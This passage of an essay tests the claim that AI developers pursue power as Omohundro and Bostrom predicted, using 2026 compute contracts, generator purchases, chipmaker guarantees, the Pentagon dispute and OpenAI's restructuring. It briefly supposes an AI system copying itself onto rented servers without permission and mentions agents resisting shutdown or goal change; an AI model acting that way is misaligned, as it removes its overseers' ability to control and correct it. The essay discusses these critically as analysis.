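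Anthropic's relationship with the large cloud companies is a standard case for business analysis. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both companies, along with Microsoft, resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own models.

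Anthropic has done most of what Pfeffer and Salancik would expect. It buys compute from many suppliers and has begun to arrange its own sites. It has also limited the power its partners gain by investing. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Amazon's stake can't exceed 12 percent, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

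OpenAI started out even more dependent on a single partner. According to the AI Now Institute (2025), Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return OpenAI agreed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and share its future revenue. Microsoft was still entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue after their exclusive partnership ended. In Ohio, by contrast, OpenAI will lease directly from the site's owner, without a cloud company in between (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). However, Nvidia will be the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the campus, so OpenAI has partly replaced one powerful supplier with another.

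Suppliers can depend just as much on their customers. The AI Now Institute found that CoreWeave, a cloud start-up backed by Nvidia, relied almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft while also trying to compete with them.

Resource dependence explains the form of these deals better than their size. It explains why Anthropic would buy from six suppliers rather than one, but not why it would buy seven gigawatts rather than two. It resembles the convergence reading more than the other business theories do, because it applies to charities as well as companies and predicts that organisations with very different purposes will try to control what they need. But its prediction is more selective, since organisations should care most about resources that are both critical and hard to replace. The developers' contracts fit this fairly well, as they lease powered sites for up to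 20 years but license text for only a few years at a time.

### Managers who like growth and investors who pay for it

Managers may want a bigger company than its owners do. Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that this is a particular danger when a company has free cash flow, meaning cash left over after it has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like that money back, but managers may prefer to spend it because running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. Jensen thought debt could help, since a company that must make regular payments to lenders has less money to waste.

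Meta fits this description best. Its advertising business produces a great deal of cash, and its shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg if they think he is spending too much of it on data centres. But that cash may no longer be enough. In October 2026 Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, which outside investors could refuse to provide.

The theory fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because neither has had large surplus profits to spend and both have had to raise money for growth from investors. Anthropic also didn't spend that money as soon as it arrived. By thezvi's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, although much of this will go towards contracts it has already signed. Those contracts restrict its managers somewhat as debt would. But debt requires a company to pay cash to its lenders, whereas a compute contract requires it to spend the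 cash on growth, so Jensen's remedy wouldn't work here.

A developer that wants to grow needs somebody to fund it. The AI Now Institute attributes much of the spending to fear of missing out, as companies across the economy feel they must have an AI strategy. Lenders have been more cautious. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, one fund manager described Anthropic as having "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations" and said its credit rating would depend partly on how agencies viewed its circular dealings with suppliers.

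Investors stopped one deal from growing as large as planned. Nvidia at first intended to guarantee OpenAI's commitments for the whole Ohio site, which could have come to about $250 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia's shares fell by about 5 percent in July when the talks became public, which Fortune (2026) attributes to concern about circular financing. The companies then reduced the guarantee to $105 billion. How much a developer can acquire therefore depends partly on investors' confidence, whatever its own goals require.

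Managers in every industry may enjoy running a larger company, so Jensen's theory can't explain why AI companies in particular have grown so fast. It also doesn't explain why they chose compute, since an executive who only wanted a bigger company could buy competitors, open offices or hire salespeople instead.

### Chipmakers that finance their customers

A chipmaker can sell more chips if it helps its customers pay for them. It can lend them money or invest in them, but the largest recent deals use guarantees. Someone else lends the money, and the chipmaker promises to cover part of the loss if the customer fails.

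Broadcom announced such a deal, worth $63 billion, on 26 October 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults on the lease, the new company can sell the equipment. If the sale raises less than 72.5 percent of the sum still outstanding, Broadcom will make up the difference.

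Suppose $40 billion is outstanding when Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom has guaranteed 72.5 percent of that, or $29 billion. If the equipment sells for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $14 billion and the financiers lose the remaining $11 billion. If it sells for $30 billion, Broadcom pays nothing. The guarantee therefore costs Broadcom most when used chips are nearly worthless. The chips are Google's TPUs, which fewer customers can use than Nvidia's, so they may be harder to lease to someone else.

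Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of lease payments with convertible notes, a kind of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. Rijo reports that this interest adds to the debt and doesn't have to be paid in cash. If interest compounded once a year, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.54 billion after five years.

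Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus applies to data centres, not chips. The table compares the two guarantees. The Broadcom information comes from UA.News, and the Nvidia information comes from Avcioglu's *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (2026) and ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

| | Broadcom's guarantee | Nvidia's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
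| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the developer leases | Chips and networking equipment | Nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity |
| Owner | A company created for the deal | SB Energy |
| When it takes effect | Once the equipment is operating; deliveries start in 2027 | As each building becomes ready, from 2028 |
| Maximum payment | About $43 billion | $105 billion |
| What the chipmaker gains | It sells the equipment | With some exceptions, only its chips go into the buildings |

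If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site, and Nvidia pays the shortfall against a guaranteed minimum value. For example, if a building had a guaranteed value of $10 billion and sold for $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, though it might not be able to if it is bankrupt. Nvidia's maximum exposure will rise as the buildings open and then fall as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by November 2026.

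Accounts differ on what Nvidia has guaranteed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says it also covers defined portions of lease and power payments. The size of the guarantee fits Nvidia's description better, because it comes to nearly $25 billion per gigawatt, well above the $14 billion that Epoch AI estimated for everything in a data centre except the computing hardware. The comparison is loose, since costs may be higher in Ohio and Epoch's figure dates from 2025.

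Nvidia has a lot to gain from the arrangement. It expects OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, including a possible extension in Ohio, to represent about $600 billion of Nvidia computing equipment through 2030. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mostly because of multi-year orders for memory. Nvidia has ordered so many components that it needs customers who can afford the finished chips.

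The risk is that several losses would coincide. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, when Nvidia would also be losing sales elsewhere and empty data centres would be hard to let. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, made a similar point about the Broadcom deal, saying that guarantees may protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

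Nvidia has tried to answer the complaint that it is paying for its own sales. It is working with financial institutions on a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia says these institutions will judge each customer and project independently. If they do, the financing will be less circular, although it will still pay for Nvidia's chips.

Supplier financing best explains how companies that lose money can sign such large contracts, and it helps explain why commitments grew so quickly in 2026. It doesn't explain why the developers wanted the chips. Easy credit may persuade a company to buy more, but usually only if it already wanted to buy. OpenAI concluded in 2017 that it needed billions of dollars a year, long before any chipmaker offered to guarantee its leases.

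### What a friendly law is worth

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, help it fix prices, or favour products that people use alongside the industry's own. Electricity is such a product for AI developers, so faster permits for power stations help them much as a subsidy would.

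Stigler also explained why a small industry can defeat a much larger public. Suppose a rule adds $10 a year to the electricity bills of 50 million households and saves one developer $500 million. Hardly any household would hire a lobbyist over $10, but the developer could hire hundreds and still profit.

Lobbying costs a frontier developer very little compared with what it might save. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so a finished site that waited a month for its grid connection would cost about $700 million. That is nearly 190 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. A developer could therefore justify the spending on financial grounds alone, without a grand mission or any special desire for power.

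Companies may ask for rules that cost them money if the rules hurt their competitors more. A safety test that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Anthropic's support for safety rules could therefore be self-interested.

That explanation seems incomplete, because OpenAI is also large enough to absorb the cost of the rules, yet its president helped to fund the other side in the 2026 elections. Perhaps the rules would burden OpenAI's products more, Anthropic gains customers by looking careful, or the two companies' leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. Stigler's theory is about what an industry has in common, so it explains much less when companies in the same industry want opposite laws.

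### Is profit the one goal they all share?

These explanations raise a serious objection to the convergence reading. Every developer has investors who want profit, and that one shared goal could explain the purchases that the convergence reading attributes to many different goals. On this view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would buy compute for the same reason that three bakeries buy flour, and their missions would matter mainly for recruitment and advertising.

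The business explanation doesn't require anyone at these companies to be greedy. A founder who cares only about curing diseases still has to show investors a return, or they will put their money elsewhere. A developer therefore has to behave like a company that is profitable or soon will be, whatever its own goals are.

Suppliers impose the same pressure through their contracts. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest on its notes to Broadcom rises from 9 to 13 percent, and Broadcom can exchange the notes for shares at 85 percent of the market price. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic gave its partners few votes, but it has strong reasons to earn the revenue they expect.

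One reply is that profit may itself be a means to the founders' goals. Anthropic's seven founders say in its prospectus that the company's mission is the single goal guiding all their efforts, according to newmoney's Greek report *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The company's legal structure gives this some support, because the special share that gives the founders their majority of votes carries no right to profits, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors.

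Anthropic's accounts contain a smaller piece of evidence. Its third-quarter operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion just before its share sale. A company that cared only about impressing investors might have avoided such a programme. But matching donations may also attract and keep staff who want to give money away, which would make it an unusual form of pay.

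If the reply is right, founders with different goals converge on running a profitable AI company, and business analysis explains why such a company needs gigawatts of electricity, long leases and support in Congress.

The convergence reading can still hold if developers seek profit as a means to their missions, but it then becomes much less distinctive, because nearly everyone who runs a business wants the money for something else. A baker may sell bread to put her children through university, and we can explain that without a theory of artificial agents. To show that the reading applies to frontier developers in particular, its proponents would have to identify purchases that the developers' missions call for but the pursuit of profit doesn't.

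## What does the reading predict that business analysis does not?

Frontier developers would buy a lot of compute whether they wanted profit or general power. The size of their purchases therefore can't show which they want, but the terms of their deals might. A company that only wants profit values a resource by what it expects the resource to earn. If the convergence reading is right, developers also value a resource because it would help them with whatever else they might want to do. They should then sometimes pay more for flexibility or control than they expect to earn back, and hesitate to sell power to a rival even at a good price.

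Omohundro and Bostrom made no such predictions about companies. The predictions follow from their thesis only if a developer values being able to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and a defender of the reading could reject that assumption. The table applies the predictions to five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | If the developer wants general power | If it wants profit | What happened | Better fit |
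|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute contracts | It pays extra for the right to leave | It gives up that right to secure scarce machines or a lower price | It can't cancel most of the contracts | Business analysis |
| Anthropic's generators | It owns its power supply wherever it can | It owns its power supply only where suppliers are slow or unreliable | It reportedly took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts during a shortage | Both fit |
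| Sales of compute to rivals | It keeps compute from rivals, or keeps the means to take it back | It sells when the rent exceeds what its own use would earn | SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to Anthropic | Business analysis |
| OpenAI's spending targets | It cuts them only when it can't raise the money | It cuts them when expected returns fall or money costs more | The target fell, then rose again within months | Both fit |
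| Anthropic and the Pentagon | It keeps a powerful customer | It keeps the customer unless refusing brings in more business | It refused, and sued | Neither fits well |

### Contracts that Anthropic can't cancel

In September 2026 Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. About 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic did not use the machines, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The next table draws on CNA, Mint's *Explained* and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

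| Supplier | Who can end the contract early? | What if Anthropic needs less? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, but only after a material breach by Amazon | It pays any shortfall below $110 billion |
| Google | Mostly nobody, except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected | It pays any shortfall below the agreed minimum |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, but only if Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it | It still pays |
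| Broadcom (leases) | Neither side, except after a default | It still pays |
| SpaceX | Either side, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 | It can leave |

If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion and receive nothing in return. It could leave one of the SpaceX agreements around the end of April 2027 at the earliest, and the other around the end of June 2027.

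Most of these terms seem to reduce a company's options, and the theorem about options gives no reason for a purchase that leaves a company with fewer possible futures. But a firm contract also binds the supplier. Suppose a company can sign now for computing capacity at a price of 100, and thinks high and low demand for AI are equally likely. The capacity will be worth 180 if demand is high and 40 if it is low, both to this company and to anyone else who might rent it.

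| Who can cancel? | Company's gain if demand is high | Company's gain if demand is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Only the company | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Either side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either side can cancel, the supplier cancels when demand is high, because it can get 180 elsewhere, and the company cancels when demand is low. With a firm contract, the company gives up the option of doing without the machines but keeps the option of having them when demand is high.

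The company would most like a contract that only it can leave, but a supplier will charge for that. A supplier that spends 90 building the capacity earns 10 from a firm contract at 100. To earn the same on average from a contract the company can leave, it has to charge 160. At that price, the company's average gain is also back to 10. A company that cares only about average profit therefore has no reason to prefer either contract, while one that valued flexibility for its own sake would pay the 160.

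Anthropic mostly signed firm contracts, perhaps because it had little choice. Observer points out that suppliers of scarce infrastructure can demand long commitments in exchange for access. Anthropic also told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If it believes that, running short of compute would look worse to it than paying for too much.

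Anthropic has more freedom over how it uses the machines than over whether it pays for them. Tom's Hardware reports that its prospectus called compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move capacity from serving customers to training a new model. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, it has also written software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but a buyer seeking better prices would do the same.

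Even some of Anthropic's capital depends on the company continuing to expand its computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, released in portions of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of capacity.

According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the "cone of uncertainty" around Anthropic's need for compute was so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. A company preparing for many different futures would respond by holding more cash and signing fewer ten-year contracts. Anthropic's contracts make more sense for a company that has bet on frontier AI, whether for profit or for its mission.

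### Buying the generators instead of the electricity

AI developers usually leave power generation to utilities and energy companies. In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $3.4 billion on 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, the *Financial Times* reported. Anthropic took over orders that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had placed with Caterpillar about two years earlier. OnePWR needed more money to complete them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.

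Anthropic first considered buying electricity from OnePWR but reportedly switched to the generators because it wanted more control, according to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*. Neither company had confirmed the deal, so the evidence about Anthropic's motive is second-hand.

AI developers have a strong business reason to want generators that somebody ordered two years ago, because American buyers now wait six years on average for large turbines and generators. Worldwide orders for turbines exceed 100 gigawatts, while manufacturers can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. Anthropic warned investors that transformers and substations can also take years to arrive, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026).

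The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of data centre costs $44 billion to build. An idle one-gigawatt site costs about $700 million a month, so generators that let it open three months sooner would pay for themselves, not counting gas.

Delivery delays explain why Anthropic wanted these generators, but they don't fully explain why it wanted to own them. If OnePWR had kept the orders and sold Anthropic the electricity, the machines would have come off the same production line at the same time. But OnePWR might have failed to find the money, and Anthropic removed that risk by taking over the orders. Arash Nazhad, a banker at Stifel, similarly says in TechRadar's *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators* that companies that own power equipment believe they can better protect themselves from "disruptions beyond their control".

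Other developers have made similar purchases. xAI bought $2 billion worth of mobile gas turbines, and Alphabet bought the energy developer Intersect, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). In July 2026 SpaceX acquired APR Energy, whose mobile generators can produce more than a gigawatt, and in August it emerged that Musk's business was starting to make turbine parts itself. OpenAI also has gas power at its Abilene site, but there the site's developer, Crusoe, bought the 29 turbines. OpenAI didn't own any data centres outright in March 2026 either, according to Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. So the developers have all sought electricity, but they haven't all sought to own the equipment that makes it. (OpenAI may simply have lacked the money.)

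A company that wanted control for its own sake would keep its gas generators even after grid power became cheaper. Anthropic may face that choice within a few years, because analysts expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030. If Anthropic kept buying generators where the grid was cheap and reliable, insurance would no longer be a good explanation.

### Renting computers to a competitor

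In February 2026 Musk accused Anthropic's models of bias and called this "misanthropic and evil". Three months later Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. By the third quarter one customer, which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic, was providing 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

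SpaceX also rents computers to Google, which will pay $920 million a month until mid-2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). (The figure in the title is in Singapore dollars.) Both customers compete with Grok, SpaceX's own family of models.

*SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026) reports that SpaceX presented this to investors as a "dual monetization strategy" for its data centres and said it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers. Willison (2026) quotes the filing as saying that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting part of the site to Anthropic. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the deal shows the computers are valuable whatever happens to Grok.

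The cloud companies had less reason to hesitate, because they were renting out computers long before Anthropic existed. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Microsoft sells to Anthropic while holding a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $135 billion when the deal was announced. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the companies would increasingly be one another's customers, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Interests can also conflict within a company as large as Google, where the cloud staff gain from a sale that helps a competitor of the AI researchers.

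Even if compute is the main route to power in AI, a power-seeking company might rent compute to a rival, because it can use the rent to build more. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity Anthropic is renting, it will collect $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. Before running costs, a year's rent would cover about 85 percent of Epoch's estimated cost of a new one-gigawatt data centre.

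Giving up compute now to get more later makes sense only if the later compute will still matter. A leader who expected some developer to gain an overwhelming advantage within a year or two would be foolish to rent Anthropic the machines it might use to gain that advantage. The sales suggest that the sellers don't expect this soon, or that they think Anthropic would have found the machines elsewhere.

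A seller also gains some power over its customer. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers' compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". SpaceX will have the most power of this kind, because from early 2027 it can take its computers back at 90 days' notice. In November, after a rumour that the contract would end by mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen, according to Infobae. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much less able to threaten withdrawal, because their contracts are firm.

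A power-seeker might rent computers to a rival, but this explanation requires assumptions about when AI will become decisive and how the seller plans to use its leverage over the rival. The business explanation requires only a customer willing to pay more than the machines would otherwise earn.

### OpenAI's changing target

In November 2025 the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and said "Enough", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. Three months later OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion by 2030.

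| Date | OpenAI's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments over about eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute by 2030 |
| July 2026, press reports | $750 billion | Compute by 2030 |
| July 2026, private presentation | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

Journalists often described the February change as a cut of more than half, but the two figures cover different periods. Futurism gives 2030 as the end date for the $1.4 trillion, whereas Altman wrote that November that the commitments ran over about eight years. If OpenAI had spread the money evenly, five of those years would have come to $875 billion, so the cut was closer to a third. (Companies usually spend more in the later years of such a plan, which would make the cut smaller still.)

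Investors seem to have been the main reason for the cut. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, said OpenAI had realised that the market "doesn't necessarily appreciate the reckless approach to growth and spending". Nvidia had planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but in March Nvidia's chief executive said its recent $30 billion investment might be the last before OpenAI's public offering.

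*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the lowered target had risen to $750 billion by July, and that OpenAI wanted the extra compute to give its models an edge over competitors. A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, 43 percent higher than in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that part of the increase may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute.

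Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of how much cash it would burn by 2030, from about $305 billion to $278 billion. It could plan to use more compute while burning less of its own cash because partners were financing much of the construction.

A developer that wanted power however much it had to spend would not have lowered its target, so this case counts against the crudest version of the convergence reading. But OpenAI may have wanted just as much compute in February as before and been unable to afford it. One test is whether the target rises when money is easier to get, and OpenAI raised its target within five months.

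A buyer with an unlimited appetite would behave this way, but so would a profit-seeking company if its partners took on more of the cost and its rivals were making compute more valuable. OpenAI kept buying in November, signing a six-year contract for 457 megawatts with the cloud company TensorWave, ServerNews reports. It was then on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 but expected its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A company that believes such a forecast has a business reason to keep buying, even if it has no desire to gain power.

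The two accounts would predict different behavior if investors offered plenty of money just as the expected return on compute was falling. A company that wanted power would keep buying compute when one that wanted profit would stop. OpenAI hasn't yet been in that position.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in July 2025. In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. When it wouldn't drop them, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which was meant to keep defence contractors from using its models in military work.

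Anthropic sued. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* observed that no company of Anthropic's size had gone public during such a federal court fight. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the breakdown and said it contained similar limits.

The contract was worth at most about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The label threatened much more, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all do business with the military. Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill on permits, chip exports and regulation.

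If Anthropic had wanted only general power, it should have given in to the Pentagon, which can offer money, influence and protection. The same is probably true if it had wanted only profit. Refusing had some commercial benefits, since Claude topped Apple's US download chart within days and some of Anthropic's researchers might have left if it had agreed. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on new subscribers to make up for a government campaign against it.

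The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders cared about the two exceptions and were willing to risk a lot for them. Their refusal is of the same kind as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, and it shows that a developer's values can affect which resources it accepts.

The refusal was about how a customer could use the models, not how much the company should acquire. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute grew enormously in the same year. thezvi finds that its prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company doesn't plan to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's principles evidently rule out some customers, but there is little sign that they limit its growth.

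### Good intentions and restraint

The convergence reading gives a reason to doubt that a company with a generous mission will be modest in what it acquires. Suppose that 90 percent of companies that want only profit would double their compute if they could, and that 85 percent of companies that sincerely want to benefit humanity would too. Learning that a developer is sincere would then hardly change a forecast of how large it will become. Its intentions would still affect what it did with the compute, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

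The convergence reading predicts that a non-profit or government laboratory with no investors or rivals would still seek resources, provided its goal was hard to satisfy. Business analysis gives no reason to expect this, because it explains resource acquisition by pressure from investors and competitors. Where that pressure exists, the two lead to much the same conclusion, even about well-meaning companies. The nearest example of a laboratory without it is OpenAI in 2017, which estimated its needs as a non-profit but had DeepMind to compete with.

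The two accounts probably differ most clearly in what they predict would happen if a government took over every frontier developer in the world and removed the shareholders. With no profits to earn and no market to defend, the business reasons for expansion would be gone, though managers might still enjoy running something large. If the convergence reading is right, the merged laboratory would keep seeking more computers as long as it was trying to cure every disease or build a superintelligence.

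The reading also lets people judge companies and AI systems by the same standard. Suppose an AI system copied itself onto thousands of rented servers without permission to cure diseases faster. Safety researchers would be alarmed, and the system's good purpose wouldn't reassure them much. People who agree with them shouldn't treat a company's good purpose as proof that its expansion is safe.

The comparison can also favour companies. A developer usually buys computers openly and with its board's approval. Anyone who thinks this makes the purchase acceptable should also accept an AI system renting a server within a budget its operator has set. In both cases it matters whether the people affected had a say and whether anybody can undo the decision. For example, the Southern Environmental Law Center is challenging the emissions permits for xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, but nobody could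 raise such a challenge against an AI system that had acquired its resources in secret.

Applying the same standard to companies and AI systems can lead to different verdicts. Companies act slowly, leave documents behind and have employees who can object or resign, so outsiders have more time to stop a company than an AI system.

### Could any purchase refute it?

A determined defender could make all five cases fit the convergence reading. Firm contracts secure compute, and a right to cancel would have kept Anthropic's options open. Owning generators gives a company control, while renting them frees capital for other uses. SpaceX earns money by renting computers to Anthropic, and refusing would have held back a rival. By lowering its target, OpenAI reassured investors, who could then give it more money later. Even defying the Pentagon may have earned Anthropic a reputation useful for many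 purposes.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar complaint about psychology in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Freud's and Adler's theories could explain both men equally easily, and Popper thought this was a weakness because a good scientific theory should rule something out. Omohundro's definition of a drive makes the problem worse, because a defender of the reading can always say that a company that declined a resource had the drive and overcame it.

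The complaint is a fair one against Goal Realization, since almost anything is useful for something. But Goal Pursuit can be tested if someone says beforehand which resource a company with a given goal will seek and roughly what it will pay. Most people who apply the idea to AI companies haven't done this. They have only pointed out that past purchases were useful.

Business analysis can also explain any behavior after the fact when people use it carelessly. Any purchase is profitable under some forecast of demand, and a donation to charity can be called advertising. Economists deal with this by estimating costs and revenue first and then checking whether the company behaved as the estimates implied. Proponents of the convergence reading could likewise state their predictions before checking what the developers did.

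SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic offer a chance to test whether SpaceX puts power before profit. From early 2027 it can give notice and take its computers back. If it wants profit, it should leave them with Anthropic for as long as the rent exceeds what Grok could earn with them, but if it wants power over the future of AI, it should take them back once Grok needs them, even at a loss. If Grok is badly short of compute in 2028 and SpaceX is still renting those computers to Anthropic because the rent is good, the prediction that SpaceX would put power first will have been wrong.

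## Do the companies resist being stopped or having their goals changed?

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that an agent would seek resources and also try to keep its final goal from changing, since a later version of itself with a different goal would do little to achieve the current one. They also predicted that it would resist anyone who tried to stop it, as the chess robot does.

The prediction that companies will resist having their goals changed could help distinguish the convergence reading from business analysis. A company that wanted to benefit humanity should be willing to pay to protect that mission, even when a company that wanted only profit would drop it as too expensive. The prediction that companies will resist being stopped is less useful, because a profitable company also has reason to stay in business. But a developer whose goal was safe AI might accept being stopped, or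 even ask for it, if it came to believe that its own work was dangerous.

### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that because a non-profit has no shareholders, its directors owed their duties to its charitable purposes, and usually only the directors and a state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties. In its founding certificate, OpenAI promised that its technology would benefit the public and that the company would seek to release it openly "when applicable".

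In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. Investors agreed to limit their returns to a multiple of what they put in, up to 100 times. At the 100-times limit, if a $1 billion investment earned $150 billion, the investor would receive $100 billion and the non-profit would get the other $50 billion. The limit would matter only if the company became extremely profitable, which OpenAI said it was preparing for.

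In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would partly own but no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the non-profit and could have gone to court to stop the change. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and that October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead.

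| Date | Legal form | Limit on investors' returns | Who controls the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Non-profit | No investors | The non-profit's board |
| 2019 | For-profit arm under a non-profit | Up to 100 times the investment | The non-profit's board |
| December 2024 (proposal) | Public benefit corporation | None | Its shareholders, including the non-profit |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | None | The non-profit, through its power to choose the directors |

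The attorneys general obtained conditions about control and safety. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a Foundation committee can order the company to hold back a model. The Foundation also received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company's value rises far enough, but it lost its claim to profits above the old limit. At first, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using their power to remove company directors would largely have meant removing themselves.

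The courts had much less effect on the outcome. Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued.

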